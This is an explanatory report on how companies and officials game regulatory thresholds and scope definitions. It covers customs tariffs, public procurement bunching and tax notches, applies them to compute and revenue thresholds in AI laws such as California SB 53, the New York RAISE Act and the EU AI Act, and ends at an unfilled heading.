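# Gaming of Regulatory Thresholds and Scope Definitions, and What It Means for AI Rules

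## Regulatory thresholds, scope definitions and how AI laws use them

Many legal rules apply only to things above a certain size or of a certain kind. For example, a public body must invite bids for a bridge but not for office chairs, and a new medicine must go through clinical trials but a food supplement need not. These limits avoid imposing a rule where it would do little good. They also give people a reason to change the size, design or just the name of what they do so that they face lighter rules, and some do. Lawyers and economists have studied this in tax, customs, public purchasing and environmental law. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because most of the new AI laws use a numerical threshold or a definition to determine who must obey them.

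Customs law offers a clear case, because for years the United States charged a 25% tariff on imported cargo vans and 2.5% on passenger vehicles. Between 2009 and 2013 Ford shipped many of its Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. Once the vans had cleared customs, Ford paid a contractor to remove the seats, so buyers got cargo vans. In *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019) the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the vans belonged in the 25% class, and in 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims over the imports.

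A threshold is a measured quantity, such as the value of a contract, above which stricter duties apply. A scope definition is the wording that decides which things, activities or organisations a rule covers. Ford's dispute was over wording of this kind, which limited the lower tariff to vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". The two devices often combine in a category-defined threshold, where the category assigned to a thing determines the level of the threshold or whether it applies. European Union (EU) procurement law, for instance, sets the threshold for its full tendering rules many times higher for building works than for supplies, so a buyer can gain by calling a purchase "works".

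Gaming, as the word will be used here, means changing the size, form or description of something mainly to fall under a lighter rule, while the risk that the rule targets stays the same. There are four moves (the examples other than Ford's are invented):

- *Sizing or splitting* keeps a thing just below a threshold, or divides it into parts that each fall below. A city that must invite bids above $100,000 places two orders of $90,000 for the same road.
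- *Relabelling* puts an unchanged activity in a category with lighter duties. An agency lists a program that scores benefit claims as "business analytics" and not as AI.
- *Redesign* alters a product just enough to miss the legal test, as Ford's temporary seats did until the court ruled.
- *Narrowing the stated purpose* leaves the product alone and changes what the seller says it is for. A firm sells software that can rank job applicants and describes it in the manual as a tool for sorting documents.

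Falling on the less regulated side of a threshold does not by itself prove gaming. A bill now before the US Congress on the environmental effects of AI would require yearly reports from any facility or connected group of facilities that houses AI infrastructure and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). If the bill passes, an operator that had planned one 80-megawatt site might open two 40-megawatt sites instead. The operator is gaming the rule if the two sites stand side by side, share a power line and are separate only to avoid reporting. The phrase "connected group" seems meant to cover such cases.

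If the operator instead installs more efficient machines and needs only 40 megawatts in all, it avoids the reporting duty, but it also reduces the environmental load, which an environmental rule should encourage. If the two sites are ten miles apart and share only a substation, the operator and the Environmental Protection Agency may disagree in good faith about what "connected" means. A single 45-megawatt site that was never going to be larger also owes no report, because the drafters set the threshold at 50. Critics may think the threshold is too high, but the legislature created that gap, not the operator.

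Gaming calls for enforcement, unclear wording calls for guidance or litigation, and a gap in the law calls for amendment. These explanations can overlap, as they did in the Ford case. Ford had plainly designed its imports around the tariff, but its legal argument was good enough to persuade the Court of International Trade, which ruled in its favour in 2017. The appeals court later ruled against Ford on the same facts.

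### Training compute

Laws aimed at the most capable AI models usually set their thresholds in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and uses multiplications and additions to adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, in small steps until its outputs improve. The total is usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The similar term FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.

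American laws repeatedly use a threshold of 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A good AI chip of the early 2020s, performing about 10^15 operations a second, would take about 3,200 years to reach that total. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would take about 116 days.

The Institute for Law & AI's paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) explains the appeal of using training compute to decide which models a law covers. Models tend to become more capable as developers use more compute to train them, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. The paper also reports a common view that compute is harder to manipulate than the number of parameters or the size of the dataset, though much depends on what a law counts towards the total. The main problem it identifies is that compute is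 a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As developers learn to get more out of each operation, a dangerous model may come to need less compute than the law's threshold.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, brought the 10^26 figure into American policy. It set the reporting threshold by category of model, at 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for those trained primarily on biological sequence data. A developer with a mixed dataset would have had to decide what "primarily" meant to know which threshold applied.

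SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier law, shows how much a law's scope can depend on a single "or". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the May 2024 version covered a model if it passed 10^26 operations or could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version dropped the performance test and covered a model only if it passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The change made no practical difference at the time, since no one could train at that scale for less. Over time, though, the earlier version would have covered more models as methods improved, while the final version would have exempted more as compute got cheaper. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

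### The scope tests in December 2026

The table sets out the main current AI rules. A developer, which the EU calls a provider, is the company that builds the model or system.

| Rule | Scope test | Applies from | Who classifies first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train; strictest duties if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | 1 January 2026 | Developer |
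| New York RAISE Act | Same compute and revenue tests, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 | Developer; large ones file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, as the act defines them | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Presumably the developer |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can also designate models | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Provider, which must notify the Commission |
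| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Safety parts of regulated products, or uses on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (products) | Provider |
| US federal "high-impact AI" | Output is a principal basis for government decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Safeguards due by April 2026 | The agency that uses the system |
| FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | More than 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Main duties one year after enactment | Developer; large ones register |

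Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

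SB 53's compute threshold applies only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised model trained only on genetic sequences would probably fail that test, however much compute was used to train it. The Biden order had set a lower compute threshold for such models.

New York followed California closely. Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and signed the revisions on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The codified version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier bill text from the New York State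 Senate also covered any model produced by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The final definition has no such clause. The legislature may well have left a gap that puts a company outside the act if it distils a capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations of its own.

Illinois SB 315 is a similar law, but California's figures can't be assumed to apply to it without checking the act. It takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Large frontier developers must undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

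At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 with the familiar $500 million revenue threshold, according to a summary on Mondaq. The bill they introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers mainly by how much they spend on AI. Developers in the "very large" tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire licensed outside assessors.

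Switching the threshold from revenue to spending changes which companies count as large, in both directions. A young laboratory that has spent $2 billion on AI in three years and earned $60 million would not be large in California but would be large under the federal bill. A software company with $600 million in yearly revenue that has trained one frontier model and spent $700 million on AI over three years would be large in California but not under the federal bill. The software company would have had particular reason to like the July text, because it could have lost its state duties as a large developer without acquiring the federal ones. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill's preemption clause, which stops states from imposing their own duties in the same field, was aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

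The federal bill counts a company's revenue and spending "together with" those of its affiliates, but it describes an affiliate as an entity that controls another *through an intermediary*. California's definition covers control "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the federal wording leaves out a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend. The bill would also let the responsible official raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models come to need less compute and fall below the thresholds, only Congress could bring them back into scope.

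All of this may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that an outline Trahan released on 19 November would let stricter state laws survive. The bill as introduced lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so someone will have to reintroduce it.

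California's law applies only to models above 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25, a tenth of that. Exceeding it creates a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the law treats the model as covered unless the provider shows that the model lacks the capabilities in question. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of users.

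The Act's high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider states for it, and not on compute. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety part of certain regulated products or if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and border control. Some listed systems can claim an exemption. EU lawmakers postponed the start of these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, as European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains in its latest update.

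The American government also classifies its own AI systems by use. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, whether a system counts as "high-impact AI" depends on how far an agency relies on the system's output when making a decision.

As the table's last column shows, the party that would bear the duties is almost always the first to decide whether it has them, which is called self-classification. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to begin by assessing whether they qualify as a frontier developer or a large one. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. But a developer that concludes it is not large files nothing, and the regulator may never learn that its status was in question.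 California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

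## Economic and legal theory of why regulatory lines are gamed

A company that decides for itself whether a rule covers it can, when its plans come near the line, compare the cost of accepting the duties with the cost of avoiding them by making the product smaller, changing its description or hiring someone to defend that description. Yablon (2019) describes firms that treat legal penalties like other business risks, estimating their likelihood and size, reducing them where possible, and going ahead if the gain is worth it. *When Code Isn't Law* adds software design to lobbying and tax avoidance as a way for a group to lower its legal costs. Not every firm thinks like this, but the assumption explains much of what happens near legal lines.

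### The notch model

Economists use the term "notch" for a sudden jump in cost at a line. Shaviro (2010) describes a hypothetical 10% income tax that falls only on people earning $100,000 or more, but applies to all their income. Someone on $99,999.99 who earned one more cent would owe $10,000. Ordinary tax brackets avoid this because the higher rate applies only to income above the line. Regulatory thresholds usually create a notch, because crossing one triggers a full duty, such as holding a tender or hiring an auditor.

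Suppose a private water company must hold a public tender for any purchase above $100,000, and each tender costs it $8,000 in staff time and delay. The company can avoid the tender by buying less than it wants. Cutting a purchase by d thousand dollars costs it 0.05d² thousand dollars in lost usefulness, so the loss grows faster than the cut. A cut of $5,000 costs $1,250, and a cut of $20,000 costs $20,000.

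If the company wants to spend 105, it will cut the purchase to 100, because the cut loses it only 1.25 and a tender would cost 8. If it wants to spend 120, it will hold the tender. Cutting a purchase by d loses the company 0.05d², which equals the tender's cost of 8 when d is √160, or about 12.6. The company therefore cuts every purchase between 100 and about 112.6 to exactly 100. Its records will show a cluster of purchases at 100, which economists call bunching, and an empty gap just above. The gap widens with the square root of the tender's cost, so a tender costing 32, four times as much, would only double it to about 25.

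Suppose there is also a second category of purchase, like works in EU procurement, with a threshold of 200. The company can relabel a purchase to move it into this category. Relabelling costs 3 in advice and paperwork, and there is a 10% chance that an auditor will catch it and impose a fine of 20. The expected fine is 2, so relabelling costs 5 in all, whatever the size of the purchase. That is less than the 8 for a tender. Shrinking the purchase by d costs 0.05d², so it is still cheaper than relabelling for cuts of less than 10.

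| Size the company wants | With one category | With the second category |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 110 | Shrinks to 100 | Shrinks to 100 |
| 110 to 112.6 | Shrinks to 100 | Relabels |
| 112.6 to 200 | Holds a tender | Relabels |
| 200 to 207.7 | Holds a tender | Relabels and shrinks to 200 |
| Above 207.7 | Holds a tender | Holds a tender |

Between 100 and 200 the company no longer holds any tenders. Just above 200 it saves money by both relabelling and shrinking, because after relabelling it can spend up to 3 on shrinking before a tender becomes cheaper.

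This avoidance is barely visible in the records. Suppose the company wants to make ten purchases for every unit of size. With one category, it would shrink about 126 purchases to a size of 100. With two, it would shrink 100 purchases to that size and relabel another 900 that fall below the 200 line. Avoidance would be about eight times as large, but the pile of purchases at 100 would be about a fifth smaller. An investigator who plotted purchases by size alone would see nothing odd between 110 and 200. Because relabelling can make a rule ineffective over a wide range of sizes while leaving little bunching to detect, investigators have to check labels as well as sizes.

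In this example, raising the chance of a fine has little effect until it passes 25%. Above that point, the expected cost of relabelling (3 + 20p, where p is the chance of the fine) exceeds the cost of a tender, which is 8. If the state doubles the chance from 10% to 20%, the company shrinks purchases up to 111.8 instead of 110 and still relabels the rest. Above 25%, it stops relabelling and holds a tender for everything above 112.6. At the original 10% chance, the fine would have to rise above 50 to have the same effect. Real companies differ in their costs and their willingness to risk a fine, so the change would be more gradual, but a modest increase in audits could still achieve very little.

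### Two kinds of notch

*Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) distinguishes quantity notches from characteristic notches. In AI rules, a threshold such as 10^26 operations creates a quantity notch, while a scope definition such as "foundation model" creates a characteristic notch.

Jerusalem's property tax in 2010 had a quantity notch, a size above which the tax bill jumped. In one zone, the yearly rate was 40.68 shekels per square metre for apartments of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones, so crossing the line cost an owner about 1,682 shekels a year. Slemrod repeats an anecdote that some people bought two adjacent apartments and knocked down the wall between them. He also gives examples of characteristic notches, where the tax depends on a product's features. In Indonesia, low taxes on motorcycles led to a three-wheeled model with benches for up to eight passengers. In Chile, high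 taxes on cars soon led to a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats.

Slemrod has also proposed that people respond to a tax most readily by changing the timing of transactions, next by changing their accounts and other paper arrangements, and least readily by changing real activities such as work and saving. When the top US income tax rate rose in 1993, Wall Street firms, which had paid a third of their bonuses at the end of the year and two thirds at the start of the next, reversed the proportions. Slemrod thinks the evidence broadly supports this ranking but admits that nobody has explained it satisfactorily. If it also holds for regulation, more companies should respond to a rule by relabelling a product than by making costly changes to it.

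Slemrod's main conclusion is that a smooth schedule is better than a notch unless the notch is less expensive to administer or easier to understand. Under the American tax on cars with poor fuel economy, improving a car by a tenth of a mile per gallon saved the manufacturer about $800 on average if the car crossed a line, and nothing otherwise. Slemrod and a co-author calculated that these notches did more harm than good after accounting for manufacturers' costs.

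This advice is hard to apply to the many duties that do not come in degrees. A government can adjust a tax for each small change in fuel economy, but Slemrod himself finds it hard to imagine a gradual transition from simplified to full sales-tax rules. A duty to hold a tender or report an incident is similarly hard to phase in. In *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2015), written later with colleagues, he accepts that when governments have only a limited set of taxes to choose from, the best available system will generally contain notches. Governments then have to decide where to put the line. For two goods and two tax rates, his work with the economist Henrik Kleven suggests placing it close to the lightly taxed good, so that nobody can profitably invent something in between. A line close to an ordinary motorcycle would have put the eight-seater under the higher rate.

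People also respond less than the model assumes. In a study of Pakistani tax returns that Slemrod describes, many wage earners stayed just above a notch, even though they would have kept more after tax by earning less. Changing jobs or hours takes effort, and some people do not know where the line is. This objection to the model is weaker for large companies with legal departments.

### Rules and standards

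Lawyers approach the same problem through the wording of the law. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts but leave the content of a standard for a judge or official to settle afterwards. In an example from *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), a rule on water pollution lists the substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids the release of hazardous substances and lets a court decide later which ones those are. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply each time, so rules suit common conduct and standards suit rare conduct.

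Kaplow treats how detailed a law should be as a separate question, since a rule can be crude or elaborate. He thinks complex laws may be unavoidable where people devise complicated schemes to get round simple ones, as they do in tax. Complexity may even save money if it makes the schemes unprofitable. But when people report on themselves, more detail leads some of them to gather information "solely to determine how best to report their conduct". An AI developer could likewise pay experts to recalculate its training compute without learning anything about whether its model is dangerous.

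Kaplow's 1992 comparison of rules and standards treats the cost of taking care as public knowledge, but firms know more than regulators. If only the firm knows that cost, a standard lets it argue afterwards that greater care would have been unreasonably expensive. Deciding what the law requires after the firm has acted may then just move the gaming from the design stage to the hearing.

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, asks what makes a rule well worded and finds three qualities that pull against each other. A rule is transparent if everyone reads it the same way, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results that its makers wanted. He tries out three rules for retiring airline pilots:

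- No one may fly after their sixtieth birthday. This is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots.
- No one may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. This seems close to the purpose, but people will disagree about what it means.
- No one may fly whose age, eyesight, blood pressure, experience and so on fall within certain combinations in a set of tables. This may be clear and accurate, but it is laborious to use.

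Diver expects clear rules to reduce evasion, because officials can enforce them easily and would-be violators see little point in trying. But Slemrod expects bunching in complicated categories once rulings make clear which combinations of features fall on which side of the line. Much of this conflict depends on how easily people can change what the rule measures. A pilot can evade a clear age rule only by lying, but a company can change the size of a purchase, so a clear size rule gives it an exact target. Training compute is easier to change than age but harder to change than the size of a purchase.

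Diver weighs the cases that a rule wrongly includes or omits against the cost of a more exact rule. This works well if those cases are few and stay few, but less well when people look for a rule's mistakes. The tax scholar David Weisbach explained in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) how such cases can multiply. Drafters write rules for common transactions, and the rules often give the wrong answer for rare ones. Taxpayers then seek out the rare transactions, which stop being rare. Weisbach favoured adding a broad anti-avoidance standard to fairly simple rules, so that drafters would not have to foresee every scheme. He also wanted lawmakers to draw lines according to their economic effects. Slemrod considers him an exception among legal writers, most of whom judge a line by how closely it follows existing law.

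The best reply to Weisbach is that people need to rely on what the law says. *Formalism* (Schauer, 1988) argues that a rule's language can restrict the people who apply it, and sometimes should. If officials may set aside the wording whenever someone has used it cleverly, an honest company near the line cannot rely on it either. How strong this reply is depends on how often officials use that power and whether they will give a ruling in advance.

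### Creative compliance

The sociologist Doreen McBarnet gave the name "creative compliance" to meeting the terms of a law while defeating its purpose. Her *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (2010) draws on some 25 years of interviews with companies, banks, accountants and lawyers. One banking lawyer said that a new product came about when traders found out what customers wanted, looked at the pricing models, and then asked "what legal hurdles are there?"

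In her account, people found a new way round each new rule. When the law required companies to include their subsidiaries' debts in their accounts, companies created what she calls "non-subsidiary subsidiaries", which they controlled in practice but which fell outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. When the British tax authorities acted against "bed and breakfasting", in which investors sold shares and promptly bought them back to record a loss, investors switched to a slight variation called "weekending". Sometimes one department of a bank would sell a client a device for keeping debt off its balance sheet, which undermined the limits on debt that another department had written into the bank's loans to the same client.

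McBarnet believes that banks would have looked for a way round capital rules however regulators had worded them. Her interviews are good evidence of motive, which is rarely visible in statistics, and they make it hard to believe that the banks arrived at these structures by accident. They are weaker evidence of how often companies behave this way, since she studied large firms with expert advisers. Her claim may also have a limit, because under the notch model a bank that finds a way round the rules will use it only if that costs less than complying.

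In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), McBarnet and Christopher Whelan doubted that enforcing the spirit of the law, an obvious response to gaming, would work for long. Companies press regulators to explain what a broad principle requires, and the explanations become new rules that lawyers can work around. Weisbach's anti-avoidance standard has the same problem.

Rubin, writing in the *William and Mary Law Review*, objects that it is excessive to demand that lawyers honor the spirit of the law. Rubin argues that law is made of language and that a lawyer may generally treat that language as decisive, but he too accepts that creative interpretation has limits. Appeals to the spirit of a rule can also excuse breaking it. Meers and colleagues (2023) found that some people in the COVID-19 lockdowns thought they had breached the strict wording of the restrictions but kept to their purpose.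 An AI company could similarly justify skipping a required report by saying that its model was plainly safe.

### Officials who classify for the state

Sometimes a government official chooses the category, as with the American "high-impact" label for AI. Such an official does not keep the money a lighter category saves and seldom pays a fine for choosing the wrong one.

If such an official were in the water company's place, a tender would still cost the official's office 8 in work and delay, and relabelling would still cost 3 in paperwork. But public funds would cover any fine, and the official would risk only a reprimand, which feels like a cost of 2. The expected cost of relabelling is then 3.2 at a 10% chance of discovery and 5 if auditors catch every case. Both are less than 8, so for larger purchases neither more audits nor larger fines would make the official choose a tender.

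Conversely, if another department does most of the work of a tender and the official bears only 1 of the 8, relabelling at 3 makes no sense. A nervous official may even choose the stricter category when the law does not require it, because nobody gets blamed for an unnecessary tender.

Diver explains these motives more generally. Students of bureaucracy in his day thought that officials pursued budgets, votes or power, and he expects an agency to give more weight to its own costs than to the public's. Political appointees serve for short periods and want quick results. Officials under political pressure may prefer vague rules, because a clear rule draws attention to the choice they have made. Officials can also defeat a rule that binds them without openly breaking it. In *Compliant Subversion*, Hutt (2017) describes police who formally respect a suspect's right to warnings while working around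 its purpose.

### When avoidance does good

Some rules are worth avoiding. According to Diver, the newly created US Occupational Safety and Health Administration took thousands of detailed guidelines that private industry groups had written for voluntary use and made them compulsory with little scrutiny. It started to deal with the ones that made no sense only much later. In the meantime, an employer who lawfully avoided a pointless requirement saved money and did no harm.

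The water company example shows when this holds. Suppose a tender for a purchase of about 105 would bring the public only 2 in lower prices and less corruption. If the company shrinks the purchase to avoid the tender, it loses 1.25 and the public loses 2, but the tender's cost of 8 is saved, so society gains 4.75. For a purchase of 112, shrinking costs the company 7.2 and the public 2. The total of 9.2 exceeds the cost of the tender, so society loses 1.2. The company shrinks the purchase anyway, because it counts only its own loss of 7.2.

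If a tender would bring the public a benefit of 20, shrinking the purchase of 105 leaves society worse off by 13.25. Yet the company does the same thing in both cases and leaves the same pile at 100. A pile therefore shows that people are avoiding a rule, but not whether the rule was worth obeying. To find that out, someone has to measure the harm the rule prevents. Companies' own claims are not enough, since they have reason to call any costly rule pointless.

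Avoidance can also be useful to regulators. Diver expects that when people repeatedly try to get round a clear rule, policymakers will realise that it fits badly. This works only if policymakers can see the attempts, and relabelling is hard to detect.

### Predictions that evidence can test

If the notch model is right, cases should pile up just below a threshold and thin out just above it, and the pile should grow when the duty becomes more expensive. The effect should be stronger where people can more easily change the measured quantity. Where a neighbouring category has a higher threshold, its share of cases should jump just above the lower threshold, with no matching change in what people buy or build. If lawmakers raise the lower threshold from 100 to 150, labels between those values should go back to normal, because people no longer gain anything by mislabelling cases there.

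If companies honestly disagree about what a word means, their mistakes should fall on both sides of the line, and clear guidance should reduce them. If companies are gaming the definition, the mistakes should mostly favour the company that made them, and new guidance should lead to new arrangements that closely fit its wording, as McBarnet describes. Guidance may have both effects, removing scattered errors while causing companies to cluster more tightly at the line.

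Fines paid from public funds probably have little effect on officials. How they classify things is likely to depend more on who has to do the extra work and who would take the blame. Measuring the risk itself shows whether people have gamed a rule or really changed their behaviour. If a city splits one contract into two purchases, the risk of corruption is likely to stay the same, whereas the air around a factory is likely to be cleaner if the factory has cut its emissions to stay below a limit.

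## Statistical evidence from public procurement thresholds

Public procurement offers a good test of the notch model because governments record the value of each contract and many laws impose lighter rules below a fixed value. Economists in several countries have counted the contracts above and below such thresholds. They agree that officials manipulate contract values to stay below them, but disagree on whether this harms the public.

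### How the bunching estimator works

Anyone can see a pile of contracts on a chart. To measure it, a researcher has to estimate how many contracts would have been there without the threshold. The bunching estimator, which economists developed to study income tax, does this by using the contracts further away. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022), in *Procurement with Manipulation*, applied it to Italian public works in these steps:

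1. Sort the contracts by value into narrow bins, here €2,000 wide, and count the contracts in each to make a histogram.
2. Set aside the bins near the threshold, where manipulation may have changed the counts.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining counts and extend it across the bins set aside. The curve estimates what the histogram would have looked like without the threshold.
4. Just below the threshold, add up how far the actual counts exceed the curve. The total is the excess.
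5. Just above the threshold, add up how far they fall short of it. The total is the gap.
6. Divide the excess by the curve's average count per bin just below the threshold, which makes large and small data sets comparable.

Suppose the curve gives 50 contracts for every bin near a threshold of €200,000. The two bins just below the threshold hold 80 and 140 contracts, so the excess is 30 + 90 = 120, or 2.4 times an ordinary bin. The six bins just above hold 10, 20, 30, 35, 40 and 45, so the gap is also 120. Most likely, officials reduced the value of 120 contracts that would have cost slightly more than €200,000. A gap of 150 would probably mean that some purchases never happened. Splitting has a different effect, because an official who turns one contract of €396,000 into two of €198,000 adds two contracts to the excess and removes none from the bins just above the threshold.

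The method assumes that the histogram would be smooth without a threshold, which is not quite true because people like round numbers. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril 2019) found spikes in American contracts at multiples of $5,000 and $10,000, so some contracts would cluster at $100,000 under any law. Researchers also have to decide which bins around the threshold to exclude. Coviello and colleagues chose the lower edge of this range by eye and moved the upper edge until the gap above the threshold matched the excess below it as closely as possible. This assumes that officials shrank purchases rather than abandoning them, so researchers cannot use the results to test whether officials abandoned any.

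A change in the threshold gives a better check, because if the rule causes contracts to pile up at the threshold, the pile should move when the threshold does. The American threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 fiscal year, and the pile moved with it, although 2011 itself had large spikes at both values. Carril also tested the method on periods when the threshold did not change, predicting the contracts of 2008–2009 and 2015–2016 from those of the two years before each period, and the predictions were close.

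After Italy lowered its thresholds in July 2006, the cluster of contracts at €300,000 disappeared. The cluster at €200,000 remained, although the easier procedure was still available there only for urgent or unforeseeable works. Coviello and colleagues also estimated the excess at €300,000 using contracts signed after the reform instead of the fitted curve. They got 226 contracts, compared with 253 using the curve, so the Italian result does not depend much on how they drew the curve.

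### Five countries

*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studies a Czech reform that created new thresholds. *Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization, Efficiency, and Rent-Seeking* (Castro, Yarygina and Villalba, 2026) looks at Chile during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) compares Colombian buyers that faced different thresholds at the same time.

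| Country | Contracts | Threshold | What is easier below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Works, services and goods, around a 2006 reform | Several, new in the reform | The buyer may preselect the bidders |
| Italy | 35,100 public works, 2000–2005 | €200,000 and €300,000 | The buyer may more readily limit bidding to firms it invites |
| United States | Federal contracts other than research, 2006–2016 | $100,000, then $150,000 | The officer may work from informal quotations |
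| Chile | 14 million purchases, 2019–2021 | 30 UTM, an inflation-linked unit (about $1,750 in 2020) | The officer may deal directly with a supplier |
| Colombia | About 120,000 national government contracts, 2018 to March 2024 | Two, both set by the buyer's budget | The buyer may hold a simpler auction |

All five teams found bunching. In Italy, the excess was about 400 contracts just below €200,000 and 253 just below €300,000, or 0.88 and 1.25 times the number in an ordinary bin. (Coviello and colleagues describe the first figure as 88% more contracts, but their formula gives 88% of the contracts in a single €2,000 bin.) In Chile, Castro and colleagues found no bunching at 30 UTM before the government introduced that threshold in April 2020, and an excess of 7.3 on a similar scale afterwards. They also found no bunching at 25 or 45 UTM, where no rule changed.

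Palguta and Pertold found more bunching in Czech procurement of construction works and services than of goods. This fits the prediction that people bunch more where the measured quantity is easier to change. It is easier to adjust an estimate of the cost of resurfacing a road than the price of a printer. In Italy and Colombia, the buyer estimates the value that determines which procedure applies. In Italy, the administration's engineer bases this estimate on a menu of standard costs, which limits manipulation but evidently does not prevent it.

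Colombian law sorts public buyers into five categories by yearly budget and sets different purchasing thresholds for each. In 2019, a buyer in the lowest category could use the simplest auction only for contracts up to $7,112, while a buyer in the next category could use it up to about $11,000. Ivars and Olave Cruz compared buyers whose budgets lay on either side of a category boundary. The slightly larger buyers have no threshold at $7,112, so their purchases indicate what the smaller ones would probably have done without it. Relative to the larger buyers, the smaller ones had 60% more contracts just below $7,112 and 57% fewer just above it.

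### Shrinking, splitting and giving up

A contract can fall below a threshold because an official buys less, splits one purchase into several, or records a lower estimate. The legality of these can differ. In Colombia, for example, splitting a purchase is illegal, but lowering its estimated value is not. American regulations also forbid officials to split a purchase to use a simpler procedure.

Carril found little evidence that splitting purchases explained the bunching in the American data. Offices that had bought only once from a given firm in a year bunched about as much as the rest, and so did offices that had bought a given product only once. If splitting had been common, the higher threshold should have reduced the number of contracts, because officials could leave more purchases whole. Instead, the offices that had bunched most before 2011 made more purchases around the threshold afterwards,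 relative to other offices.

Carril estimates that the higher threshold led to about 4,095 extra contracts a year and $526 million in extra spending (the paper's introduction gives $546 million). About two thirds of the growth in contracts above $100,000 came from purchases that offices would not have made at all under the stricter rule. The rest came from contracts that officials no longer shrank to stay under that amount. Giving up a purchase because of the paperwork is a response to the rule, but it is not gaming.

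In Chile, splitting seems to have been the main method. Castro and colleagues looked at agency-product pairs in which most contracts had been above 30 UTM before the pandemic. After the reform, the average pair had about three more contracts a year, and its average contract was about 57 UTM smaller. Total spending did not fall, as it would have if officials had simply bought less. Disrupted supply may explain part of this, since an agency that cannot get a full order may place several small ones, but it would not explain why so many orders fell just below 30 UTM.

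Ivars and Olave Cruz conclude that Colombian officials mostly shrank contracts at the lower threshold, because the excess of contracts just below it almost equaled the gap just above it. At the upper threshold the gap was 48% and the excess only 27%, so some purchases had either disappeared or been split into contracts too small to land near the threshold. To find split contracts directly, they flagged contracts of the same type that the same buyer had announced within a week of each other, with similar durations and values within 30%. Near the upper threshold, they flagged more contracts in the comparison group than among the buyers that faced the threshold, so the search does not settle whether the missing purchases disappeared or were split.

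The effort each extra contract requires may explain why officials split purchases in Chile but not at the lower threshold in Colombia. Even the simplest Colombian procedure is an auction that takes about two weeks, whereas Chilean officials needed only a purchase order accepted by the supplier.

### Which officials manipulate

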